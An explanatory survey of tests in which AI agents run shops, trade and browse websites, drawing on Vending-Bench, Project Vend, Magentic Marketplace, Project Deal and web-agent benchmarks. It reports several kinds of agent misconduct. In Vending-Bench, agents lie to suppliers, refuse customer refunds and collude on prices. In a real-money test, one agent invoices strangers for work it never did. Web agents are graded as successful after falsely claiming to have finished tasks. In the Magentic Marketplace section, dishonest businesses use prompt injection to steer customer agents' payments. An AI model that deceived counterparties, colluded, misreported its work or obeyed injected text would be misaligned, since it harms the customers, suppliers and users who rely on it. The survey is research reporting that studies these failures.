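A shop's customers can talk to an AI agent and persuade it to lower a price, whereas traders in an anonymous market can respond to it only through their own orders. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has built a simulated vending business and several real ones, including a small shop in the San Francisco office of Anthropic, which develops Claude.

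### The simulated business

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave language models $500 and a vending machine that cost $2 a day to operate. Each agent could search the web, send emails, keep notes and check its stock and bank balance. It instructed a second agent to do the physical work of filling the machine, collecting cash and setting prices. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages and ended early if the agent failed to pay the daily fee for ten days in a row.

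The agent bought stock by looking up real wholesalers and emailing them. The language model GPT-4o wrote the replies, using web information about what each wholesaler sells. Goods arrived a few simulated days after an order.

The customers were a formula. For each product, GPT-4o chose a reference price, a normal number of daily sales, and an elasticity, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. In its simplest form, such a formula is

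sales = normal sales × (1 + elasticity × (price − reference price) / reference price).

Suppose a drink has a reference price of $2, normal sales of 10 a day and an elasticity of −1.5. At $2.40, 20 percent above the reference price, sales fall by 30 percent, to 7 a day. The program then adjusted the result for the day of the week, the month, the weather and the variety of products, and added random noise. Sales responded to the agent's prices, but customers could not ask for a discount or request a new product. The rules were the same in every run, so the environment was static.

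An agent's score was its net worth at the end, meaning its cash, including any left in the machine, plus its unsold goods at the price it had paid. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 over five runs, ahead of o3-mini with $907 and a human with $844. The other seven models did worse than the human.

The human result comes from one person who played for five hours and gained $344 in 67 simulated days, or about $5 a day. The o3-mini model gained $407, but only because its runs lasted longer, and it made less than $5 a day. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was ahead both in total and per day, but its results varied widely. In its shortest run, it tried to restock the machine before its orders had arrived, decided to close the business, and then tried to contact the FBI because its account was still being charged the $2 fee.

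Much of the profit was in stock that a real shopkeeper would still have had to sell. Only one of the ten runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini ended with more than $500 in cash. A different run had the highest net worth, and in that run the agent kept ordering new products while older ones sat in storage.

### How the real shop lost money

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs ran an experiment called Project Vend, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran a small shop consisting of a refrigerator, some baskets and a self-checkout tablet. Claudius chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers on Slack, the office's messaging service. Andon Labs restocked the shop and secretly acted as its wholesaler. The testers therefore still controlled the suppliers, and the main new element was the customers, nearly all of them Anthropic employees.

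Customers soon discovered that they could talk Claudius into discounts. It handed out many discount codes, let other people use them to lower prices it had already quoted, and gave away items ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. It also offered Anthropic employees 25 percent off. If an item costs $2 and sells for $3, that discount cuts the profit from $1 to 25 cents, so the shop must sell four times as many to earn the same profit. One employee pointed out that 99 percent of the customers qualified. Claudius agreed and announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

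The tungsten cubes caused the shop's steepest loss. An employee asked for one as a joke, and others then asked for them too. Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes would cost, then bought many of them and sold them for less than it had paid.

Claudius also missed easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It raised a price because of high demand just once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a type of citrus fruit. It kept charging $3 for Coke Zero after a customer pointed out that the staff refrigerator next to the shop had the same drink for free. For a time, it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist.

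Some of these losses came from the agent's own mistakes rather than from customers' reactions to it. Claudius quoted a price without knowing the cost, ignored the $85 margin on Irn-Bru and invented a payment account. A static test that included those situations could have revealed these mistakes. But discounts spread because customers changed their behaviour once they learned how Claudius responded to pressure.

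Some of that pressure was ordinary, since customers in many shops ask for lower prices and most people would take a free drink over a $3 one. But Anthropic writes that its employees were not typical customers and immediately tried to make Claudius misbehave. An employee who asked for a cheap cube might have wanted the cube, wanted to see Claudius misbehave, or both, so it is hard to tell which motive led to the discounts.

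Anthropic suggests that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree to requests. The simulated customers never made requests, so the simulation could hardly have exposed this weakness.

### New tools and a supervising agent

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5 ran the shop. Claudius now had a database of customers and orders, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and a stock list that always showed what each item had cost. It could also collect payment before placing an order. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin became rare.

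Anthropic also added a supervising agent, Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and reviewed financial decisions. The number of discounts then fell by about 80 percent, and the number of free items halved. But Seymour Cash approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. A full refund costs the shop as much revenue as four discounts of 25 percent on the same item, so the fall in discounts overstates the improvement. Anthropic concludes that the shop may have started making money despite its supervisor, which used the same underlying model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses.

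Anthropic gives more credit to a requirement that Claudius research the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. Claudius then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic. A second new agent also helped. It designed and ordered T-shirts and other custom goods, many of which made a decent profit.

Some of the fall in discounts came from a change in employees' behavior rather than from better tools. According to Anthropic, employees had begun to tire of pressing for deals, largely because they had moved on to other tricks. One engineer proposed fixing a price now for onions to be bought in January. The two agents drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, under which the shop would pay the difference if the price rose. At $1 a pound, the shop would have owed $140. The agents dropped the plan only when another employee told them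 that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

Other employees tried to buy gold bars below the market price. One convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had voted on a name for the supervising agent, and Claudius eventually announced that a human employee had been elected chief executive. Anthropic's staff had to step in. A count of discounts would include none of these tricks, so it could keep improving while customers found other weaknesses.

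### The Wall Street Journal test

When the employees' attempts slowed, Anthropic handed Claudius to Wall Street Journal reporters, who tested the setups from both phases. They talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that the machine went bankrupt, and a related headline gives the loss as hundreds of dollars.

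The reporters were invited to break the system and had nothing to lose by trying, so their results don't predict how much a shop would lose to ordinary customers. They do show what a determined group can take from an agent that had become reasonably good at honest business. A shop open to the public can't choose its customers, and some might spend an afternoon arguing for a free PlayStation, even if few would do so for a bag of chips.

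### Suppliers and rivals that fight back

By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). It used what it learned from them to make the simulation harder in *Vending-Bench 2*, where suppliers may quote unreasonable prices or promise one thing and deliver another. Even honest suppliers bargain for as much as they can get. Deliveries arrive late, trusted suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The changes suggest that Andon Labs thought the original suppliers and customers were too easy to deal with. But sales still depend on factors such as price, season and weather, and customers don't persuade the agent to give away items such as a games console.

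Each run now lasts a simulated year, and the score is the agent's final bank balance, so unsold goods don't count. GPT-6 Astra has the highest average score, $15,515, after starting with $500. The score excludes the developer's cost of running the model, which would be about $810 for Astra's year and would lower its profit by only about 5 percent.

Current models bargain with the simulated suppliers, and many lie to them. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda when it told a new supplier that it paid $1.00. The supplier matched the false price. Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 refused refunds to customers, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had forgotten to charge for. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the agent could see the true figure or its reasoning shows that it made the number up.

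Such conduct may make the scores overestimate real profit. A real wholesaler might ask to see the competing quote, or stop supplying a customer that hides duplicate shipments. Simulated suppliers can remember a trick for at most the rest of the run. A high score doesn't require lying, though, since Andon Labs never saw GPT-6 Astra lie. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier Claude models but earned less. That fits the idea that deception raises profit in the simulation, although other differences between the models could also explain it.

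Andon Labs also runs a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, in which several agents operate machines at the same location and can email one another. It tested three models both alone and against each other:

| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance with two rivals | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

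This is a better comparison than the one between the simulated machine and Anthropic's shop, because the same models appear in both columns. Every model earned less with rivals, and Claude Opus 5.5 moved from third place to second, though by less than $200. The averages come from six solo runs and only four games with rivals. They also don't separate two effects of competition. Rivals take customers even if they never change a price, and they may also cut prices in response to the agent.

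Some agents tried to limit competition. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price-fixing agreements in all six of its games, while Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a game in which GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon undercut it. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, an agent planned to become a rival's wholesaler so it could dictate the rival's prices. An agent's score in the Arena therefore depends on which other agents are in the game, as it does in the wider agent-to-agent markets that researchers have built.

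### Shops open to the public

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a real store in San Francisco, Andon Market, with a Claude-based agent called Luna in charge. Luna had $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. Luna hired staff, chose the stock and set prices, while people greeted customers and filled the shelves.

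Five months later, $60,000 was left. Slashdot quotes an SFGate reporter who found no other customers on a sunny weekday afternoon and described the stock as a "hodgepodge of white elephant Christmas gifts". Revenue was far below the cost of running the model. Customers could not just pay the clerk, so the reporter had to order a root beer from Luna by telephone. Luna misheard the brand name, Olipop, as "lollipop".

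A café in Stockholm, run by an agent called Mona, went through a similar decline. Business was strong in its first weeks, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November most days brought fewer than ten purchases, and that on many of those days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in. Some early customers probably came because an AI ran the café. If so, their reaction helped the agent at first but faded as the novelty wore off, so a two-week live test would have given too favourable a result.

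Customers mostly stayed away from these businesses, which is a different problem from the one at Anthropic's shop. In Vending-Bench, a reasonable product at a reasonable price sells automatically. A new store has to give people a reason to come in, and a price formula can't test whether an agent can do that.

Newer models had the same difficulty online. In December 2026, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* reported on 15 businesses that agents had invented and run with real money. According to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 for each. Together they made 12 sales worth $826 and lost $2,742, not counting the cost of running the models.

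GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 per business, despite making no sales. It spent little on advertising and turned away customers when it wasn't sure it could meet the delivery rules. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales but lost an average of $203 per business, mostly because of advertising. An earlier version of Astra also leads the simulated ranking, but it did so by earning the most rather than losing the least. Few businesses make a profit in 77 hours, so the losses are weak evidence of what the agents could have earned in a year.

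Another real-money test, Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), gave seven agents $300 each for 72 hours and also ended without revenue. Qwen 3.8 sent so many unsolicited emails that its email providers blocked it, a clear case of others withdrawing access because of what an agent did. Qwen then invoiced strangers for work it hadn't done. These invoices were part of a total of $12,431 that the testers immediately cancelled.

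### What one shop can be compared with

Anthropic's shop became profitable with better models and tools, but none of the later businesses had made a profit by the latest reports, so current models haven't closed the gap between simulated and real business. The size of that gap is unknown because Andon Market's loss, which comes from a staffed store that pays rent, isn't comparable to a Vending-Bench score, which comes from a simulated machine that costs $2 a day.

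Backlund and Petersson's best simulated result can't be compared directly with the first real shop, because it came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the real shop, with different products and customers. During the second phase, Anthropic changed the models, instructions, tools and number of locations while the shop was running, and customers changed their habits too. Margins improved, but nobody can say how much each change contributed. The first phase was also a single run. If the same model had run the same shop five times, the results might have varied as widely as they did in the simulation.

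*AutoVend* (2026), a newer test of simulated vending businesses, points out that final balances alone reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. A tester could learn more from individual sales by comparing the price an agent first quoted with the price the customer paid, as with Perold's implementation shortfall. Suppose a cube costs the shop $50, and the agent quotes $40 and then accepts $25. Of the $25 loss, $10 comes from a pricing mistake that a static test could catch, and $15 from the customer's persuasion.

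## Markets where the other side is also an AI agent

The customers in Anthropic's shop were people. In Magentic Marketplace, Microsoft's simulated market, AI agents act for both buyers and sellers, so researchers can run the same market many times, change the agents on one side and compare the results.

### How Magentic Marketplace works

In the main experiments, 100 customer agents buy from 300 business agents, which represent either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. Each customer agent receives a request for one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. It doesn't know at first which businesses can meet the request or what they charge. A purchase takes four steps:

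1. The customer agent searches and receives a list of businesses with short descriptions.
2. It sends messages to the businesses it chooses, for example to ask about parking.
3. A business agent replies and can send an offer that lists items, quantities and prices.
4. The customer agent accepts an offer by paying for it.

Bansal and colleagues calculate what each customer gains from a purchase as

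gain = V × F − P,

where P is the price and V is twice the average price of the requested items. F is 1 if the order meets the whole request and 0 otherwise. Suppose a meal costs $10 on average, so that V is $20. A customer who pays $9 at a restaurant with the requested outdoor seating gains $11. One who pays $8 at a restaurant without it loses $8. Consumer welfare is the sum of these gains. In the ideal outcome, every customer buys from the cheapest business that meets the whole request, which gives a total of about 2,200 in the restaurant market.

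### Search results and first offers

When a perfect search gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, several models came close to the ideal. With ordinary keyword search, agents had to write their own queries and look through lists of ten results. The commercial models still did better than a rule that picks the cheapest business with the right items and ignores the extras.

Longer lists of results made the agents' choices worse. These are approximate welfare totals for keyword search in the restaurant market:

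| Model | 3 results | 100 results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,000 | 1,100 to 1,400 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1,850 | 1,700 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,800 | 600 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,700 | 1,350 |
| GPT-4o | 1,550 | 1,450 |

GPT-5's drop is given as a range because the paper reports 44 percent, while Bansal and colleagues report a smaller drop in their online summary. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning. Changing the length of the list was enough to change the ranking, with GPT-4o rising from last place to second. Claude Sonnet 4 often contacted businesses that didn't sell what the customer wanted. Gemini contacted more than a hundred businesses and still chose worse than it had with three.

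Agents also tended to accept the first offer. In the restaurant market, GPT-4o and Qwen3-4B did so every time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 93 percent of cases, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 87 percent and GPT-OSS-20b in 80 percent. The lowest rate was 60 percent, when GPT-4.1 chose contractors. The published percentages are all multiples of one fifteenth, so each probably comes from 15 purchases. That is too few to rank the models, but enough to show that most of them strongly favour the first offer.

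Taking the first offer does the customer no harm when all the offers are equal, but the habit can hurt customers when a better offer arrives later or when businesses notice it. A restaurant that wins most orders by answering first has more reason to pay for faster replies than to lower its prices. Bansal and colleagues warn of such a race for speed but could not observe it, because no agent in their market learns from earlier sales. The environment is therefore static, even though both sides talk and make choices. The study's welfare totals apply to businesses that have not yet adjusted to how customer agents choose.

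### Attempts at manipulation

Some businesses in the simulation had dishonest descriptions, with fake awards, made-up customer reviews or warnings of food poisoning at rival restaurants. Others used prompt injection, which is text disguised as an instruction to the agent. The strongest version combined an emergency announcement with a false claim that the FBI was investigating competitors.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of the manipulation, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had trouble only with the strongest prompt injection. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4B sent every payment to the dishonest business when it used prompt injection. Fake awards and reviews also influenced GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4B. The result for GPT-4.1 is unclear because the paper lists it among the resistant models, but a caption in the online summary describes it as much more vulnerable than Gemini.

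The researchers wrote these texts in advance and did not revise them after seeing which failed. A real business could keep rewriting its description until sales rose, so the agents' resistance to these texts is a best case.

### Project Deal: agents that trade for real people

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had AI agents trade people's real belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. Each employee's agent then traded on Slack with a $100 budget, and people could not intervene. In the market whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees then met to exchange the goods, which included a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls.

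Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, including the one that counted, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller received $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. One broken folding bike sold to the same person for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

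Opus sellers averaged $24.18 per deal with Haiku buyers and $18.63 with Opus buyers. For the same item, Haiku buyers paid an estimated $2.45 more than Opus buyers. The rest of the $5.55 gap may come from differences in the items traded. Even the $2.45 estimate could be somewhat too high, because agents chose their own trading partners and Opus may have found better opportunities.

People hardly noticed the difference. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated Opus deals at 4.05 and Haiku deals at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. A developer who relied on user satisfaction would probably have missed the weaker model's disadvantage. Telling an agent to bargain hard had no reliable effect on its prices.

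The participants were colleagues who had volunteered, so they had little reason to exploit one another. Strangers or companies might instruct their agents differently and would have more to gain from studying how a common model bargains.

### A seller that responds to haste

When two language models bargain, it is hard to tell whether a good price reflects one agent's skill or the other's weakness. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces one side with a formula that sets its prices, and a language model only words its messages. The tested agent buys or sells a single item over at most ten rounds of alternating offers. Each side has a secret limit, the worst price it can accept. The counterpart's urgency and stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive) are also hidden. In a third of the negotiations, no price meets both limits, so the agent should leave without a deal.

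After each offer that it doesn't accept, a seller following the formula lowers its price by a share s of the distance to its limit:

new price = old price − s × (old price − limit).

The share depends on how fast the buyer has been conceding. For an aggressive seller of average urgency, in one of the more reactive groups,

s = 0.16 − 1.8c,

where c is the buyer's average recent concession as a fraction of the allowed price range.

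Suppose prices can run from $0 to $100, and a seller with a limit of $50 is asking $90. A patient buyer raises its offer by $1 each round and a hasty one by $6, and both accept the seller's price after four more rounds. This example leaves out random noise and the seller's options to accept an offer or walk away. For the patient buyer, s is 0.142, and the final price is 50 + 40 × 0.858⁴, or $71.68. For the hasty buyer, s is 0.052, and the final price is $82.31.

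| | Patient buyer pays | Hasty buyer pays |
|---|---|---|
| Seller with a fixed price | $90.00 | $90.00 |
| Seller that responds to haste | $71.68 | $82.31 |

The two buyers would get the same score in a test with only fixed-price sellers. Testing them only against this reactive seller would also be misleading, because patience doesn't always help. In the full benchmark, conciliatory counterparts are more likely to accept an offer from an agent that holds firm, while aggressive ones are less likely to. From the fifth round on, a seller may end the negotiation if the buyer's offers are still below its limit.

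Thirteen language models each played 1,800 negotiations. Nearly all closed almost every possible deal, but their gains varied widely. Claude Opus 4.6 captured 69 percent of the available gain, GPT-5.5 61 percent and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro 52 percent, although Doubao had the highest agreement rate, at 99.9 percent. A simple rule that concedes 30 percent of the remaining distance to its limit each time captured 39 percent, about twice as much as GPT-4o-mini. Most models did worst against the group made up mainly of aggressive counterparts.

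The models also made poor use of information about the other side. When Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 the exact probabilities of the counterpart's hidden traits, this closed only 1 percent of the gap between its result and a near-ideal policy's. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found the same weakness when language models bargained with each other. The models worked out what the other side valued, but this didn't reliably get them better deals, and opening offers largely decided the outcome. A counterpart that exploits what it knows could be considerably harder to face than the language models in such tests.

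### Why a fixed rule is not a learner

The TERMS-Bench seller reacts to the buyer during a negotiation, but it starts the next one with the same formula and constants. Its environment is therefore static by the definition used here. The hasty buyer in the example would pay $82.31 every time. A seller that learned would discover that this buyer always accepts after four rounds, and could keep asking $90. The patient buyer would lose its advantage too, since it accepts just as predictably.

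The TERMS-Bench project page describes a version of the benchmark in which an agent starts with $100 and deals with the same pool of suppliers for 50 periods. The suppliers still follow the formula, so only the agent could learn from earlier deals.

Zhang and colleagues fixed the opponent's formula on purpose. Every agent faces the same opponent, so differences in results must come from the agents. Knowing the formula also lets researchers calculate a nearly perfect policy, or best response, for comparison. The ranking changed little when they replaced the invented prices with ones based on Amazon products, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eleven models. But the opponent still used the same formula, so this doesn't show that the ranking would stay the same against an opponent that adapts. A developer could also tune an agent to the formula and raise its score without making it better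 at bargaining with anyone else.

### Rivals on the same side

An agent's result also depends on its competitors. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026) put nine negotiating programs into a simulated freight market, where shippers hire carriers to move goods. Every shipper bargains with every carrier. A matching step then pairs them, with shippers preferring the lowest agreed price and carriers the highest. The balanced version of the market has nine shippers and nine carriers. In the two other versions, one side has only seven.

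The table shows the average margin per negotiation for four of the programs acting as carriers, counting zero when no shipper hired them.

| Carrier program | Balanced | Carriers scarce | Shippers scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates another program's offers | $98.50 | $111.90 | $65.10 |
| Learned in one-on-one bargaining | $90.40 | $142.00 | $40.80 |
| Calculates the best expected offer | $79.80 | $78.70 | $75.40 |
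| Learned while competing with rivals | $28.70 | $35.50 | $36.40 |

A different program led in each market, although the leaders in the balanced market were too close to separate statistically. The program trained one-on-one got work in 62 percent of negotiations in the balanced market and 16 percent when shippers were scarce. It earned more per job when shippers were scarce, about $255 compared with $146. It had learned to get a good price, but its training had never included a rival that might offer the shipper a lower one.

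Training with rivals solved that problem but had drawbacks. The last program in the table found work at least 92 percent of the time, but at low margins. As a shipper, it came last in two of the three markets. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the information it had in training and in the tournament.

They also tested nine language models, which lost 32 of 36 comparisons with the two strongest programs and won none. These were older models with at most 72 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about today's best models. One of them, DeepSeek-R1 70B, found a partner only 2.5 percent of the time because its replies, generated on a single computer, kept exceeding a 90-second limit. Faster hardware might remove this friction.

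A rival can lower an agent's result even if the agent's own work doesn't change. In Kim and colleagues' simulated market for answers, Llama 3.3 received 14.4 percent of the questions before the stronger Qwen3 entered and 5.6 percent afterwards.

### When everyone adopts the better agent

The price effects in Project Deal allow a rough calculation of what an upgrade is worth. Consider a person who sells one item and buys another in a market that starts with only Haiku agents. Let u be 1 if this person upgrades to Opus and 0 if not, and let x be the share of other people who have upgraded. The sale brings in 2.68u − 2.45x dollars more than before, and the purchase saves 2.45u − 2.68x dollars. Together,

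gain = $5.13 × (u − x).

The first person to upgrade from Haiku to Opus gains $5.13. Once everyone else has upgraded, a person who also upgrades is no better or worse off than at the start, while one who keeps Haiku loses $5.13. Everyone therefore has a reason to switch, but nobody gains once all have switched. A test of one Opus agent among Haiku agents would measure the $5.13 gain correctly but would poorly predict results in a market full of Opus agents. These figures assume that the two price effects add together and that the number of deals stays the same.

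In Magentic Marketplace, the advantage of replying faster would also largely disappear if every restaurant bought a faster agent. Each would win about as many orders as before but pay more for computing. When many traders copy the same strategy, crowding can even turn a profit into a loss.

Some improvements, such as settling sooner, would leave more for buyer and seller to share however many people adopted them. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), language models bargained with each other over supply contracts and reached agreement 98.9 percent of the time. But they took an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 for theoretically rational negotiators. After accounting for the cost of delay, the models kept 66.2 percent of the possible gain, while the rational negotiators kept 96.4 percent.

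A stronger model could also help everyone by finding trades that a weaker one misses. In the mixed runs of Project Deal, people with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku, but some of those deals may have come at the expense of Haiku users. The all-Opus market that counted had 186 deals, while the other three runs, two of them mixed, averaged about 199, so there is no evidence here that more Opus agents lead to more trade overall. Anthropic did not run a market with only Haiku agents, which would have been the most direct comparison.

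## Websites that turn AI agents away

In the simulated markets, every buyer's agent could at least contact the sellers, but a real website can refuse to serve an agent. Most tests of web agents either cannot include such refusals or leave them out of the score.

### Tests on copies and on live sites

WebArena has 812 tasks on five websites that the testers host themselves, so nobody running these copies has a reason to turn an agent away. *FocusMem* (2026), which used both self-hosted and live sites, counts every task on its self-hosted sites as reachable. Even so, the best agents completed only 62.3 percent of the tasks on *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a newer benchmark built to be reproducible.

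WebVoyager uses live websites instead, with 643 tasks on 15 sites, including Amazon and Google Flights. By early 2025, some developers were reporting success rates of almost 90 percent. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) suspected that these scores were too high. They built Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 live sites, and had people grade six agents. OpenAI's Operator completed 61 percent of the tasks, Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56 percent, and the other four completed 28 to 31 percent.

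Blocking can explain little of this fall, because Xue and colleagues left out sites with strong protection against bots. Harder tasks explain much of it. To compare difficulty, they built a very simple agent that typed a query into Google and opened one of the results. It solved 51 percent of sampled WebVoyager tasks but only 22 percent of sampled Online-Mind2Web tasks.

Operator's results also suggest that task difficulty helps explain the lower scores. It completed 83 percent of the easy tasks, which take a person at most five steps, close to the 87 percent that OpenAI had reported on WebVoyager. Browser Use, another agent, completed only 55 percent of the easy tasks, although its developers had reported 89 percent, so difficulty probably doesn't fully explain its lower score.

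Lenient grading probably explains part of the rest. WebVoyager's automatic judge, a language model that reviews the agent's final answer and screenshots, agreed with human graders on only 71 percent of Browser Use's attempts. It often accepted answers in which an agent claimed to have done something it had not. *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) also reports that Browser Use's developers removed 55 tasks as impossible and rechecked by hand only the attempts that their judge had not passed, so rechecking could only raise the score.

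Akkil and colleagues also tested Operator on a revised version of WebVoyager with clearer instructions, fewer trivial tasks and two human graders per attempt. Operator scored 68.6 percent. A person could step in when a site displayed a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from programs, so blocking can't account for much of this drop either.

### Scores in 2026

Scores on Online-Mind2Web have since risen sharply. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reported a score of 92.8 percent for that model. The same model scored 67.3 percent on WebArena-Verified, which uses self-hosted sites, so tests on live sites aren't necessarily harder. Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web*, a page of published results, lists a Browser Use system at 97 percent, graded by its developer's own judge. *HyWe* (2026) lists the later GPT-5.5 at only 74.7 percent.

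Differences in grading make these figures hard to compare. Steel.dev gives two scores for each of four agents, one from human graders and one from WebJudge, the automatic judge that Xue and colleagues developed:

| Agent | Human graders | WebJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Navigator | 78.7% | 64.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 69.0% | 57.3% |
| Claude 4.0 | 61.0% | 47.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 55.0% | 59.3% |

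Claude 4.5 ranks last when humans grade the results and second when WebJudge does. Web agents have clearly improved since Operator scored 61 percent, but a ten-point difference between the scores two developers announce may be due to the judge.

### Counting the tasks an agent could not reach

Suppose a test has 125 tasks, and websites refuse to serve the agent on 25 of them. The agent completes 80 of the other 100. A tester who drops the 25 tasks reports 80 percent, while one who counts them as failures reports 80/125, or 64 percent. If a is the share of tasks the agent can reach and s is its success rate on those, then

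score on all tasks = a × s = 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

The 80 percent measures how well the agent uses websites, and the 64 percent is closer to what a user would get. Dropping the refused tasks is like leaving unfilled orders out of a trader's results. But counting each refused task as a complete failure can be too harsh, because an agent that one shop refuses may find the same shoes at another.

Dropping tasks can also reverse a ranking if each developer drops a different set. A second agent that every site admits might complete 90 of the 125 tasks, or 72 percent. It would rank below the first agent, which scored 80 percent, even though it completed more tasks.

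Published studies handle blocked tasks in different ways. Akkil and colleagues reviewed eleven evaluations on WebVoyager and found that three counted CAPTCHAs as failures and the other eight did not report how they handled them. *FocusMem* kept 266 of Online-Mind2Web's 300 tasks, while *RMSWeb* (2026) kept all 300. In *WebFovea* (2026), which used a different set of tasks, 16 of 100 sites were unreachable from the developers' network.

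Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, are unusually open about the effect. They removed nine sites from Online-Mind2Web because at least half of the attempts there had ended at a CAPTCHA or a similar barrier. This left 280 tasks. From WebVoyager they removed 107 tasks: 43 because Cambridge Dictionary blocked their network, and 64 because they were impossible or out of date. They used the same reduced sets for every agent, so they avoided the ranking problem. They also ran one agent on the full sets:

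| Benchmark | All tasks | Reduced set |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 60.3% | 69.2% |
| Online-Mind2Web | 25.7% | 26.1% |

Blocking explains at most half of the nine-point difference on WebVoyager. Even if the agent failed all 43 Cambridge Dictionary tasks, removing only those tasks would have raised its score to no more than 64.7 percent.

Dropping the blocked tasks barely changes the agent's score on Online-Mind2Web, partly because the barriers did not stop every attempt. The percentages imply that the agent completed 4 of the 20 removed tasks. The agent was also weak, and failures on blocked tasks can't lower an already low score by much. An agent that completes 90 percent of the 280 remaining tasks would score 84 percent on all 300 if it failed the other 20. As agents improve, dropping blocked tasks therefore changes their scores more.

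These sets also understate how common blocking is across the web, because the designers of both benchmarks tried to avoid protected sites. The nine sites that Pham-Dinh and colleagues removed, including Target and CVS, had presumably passed that check in 2025. The sites may have tightened their rules since then or blocked the particular network the testers used.

### How many sites block agents

*Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) provides a better estimate. On 30 September 2026, its program visited the home pages of 555 sites, each under two declared profiles. Of these sites, 119 (21 percent) challenged or refused at least one profile.

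Access problems varied widely by type of business. They affected 8 percent of sports and venue sites and 8.4 percent of hotels and similar businesses, but 29.2 percent of retail sites and 42.9 percent of travel sites. The travel figure is based on only 35 sites, 15 of which had problems, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 28 to 59 percent.

Many of these sites rely on the same few companies to recognise and stop bots. In the study, 91 of the 119 sites used an identifiable service, and 61 of those used the same one. If that provider changed its default treatment of an agent, the agent could gain or lose access to dozens of sites at once. A tester who treated each site's decision as independent would underestimate how much an agent's results could suddenly change.

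Some refusals may be unintended. *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* (Parvez, 2026) attributes blocking to security measures, deliberate policy, or mistaking agents for scrapers, which copy a site's content in bulk. Twelve sites in the census published a file intended to help language models use the site, but neither profile could read their home pages.

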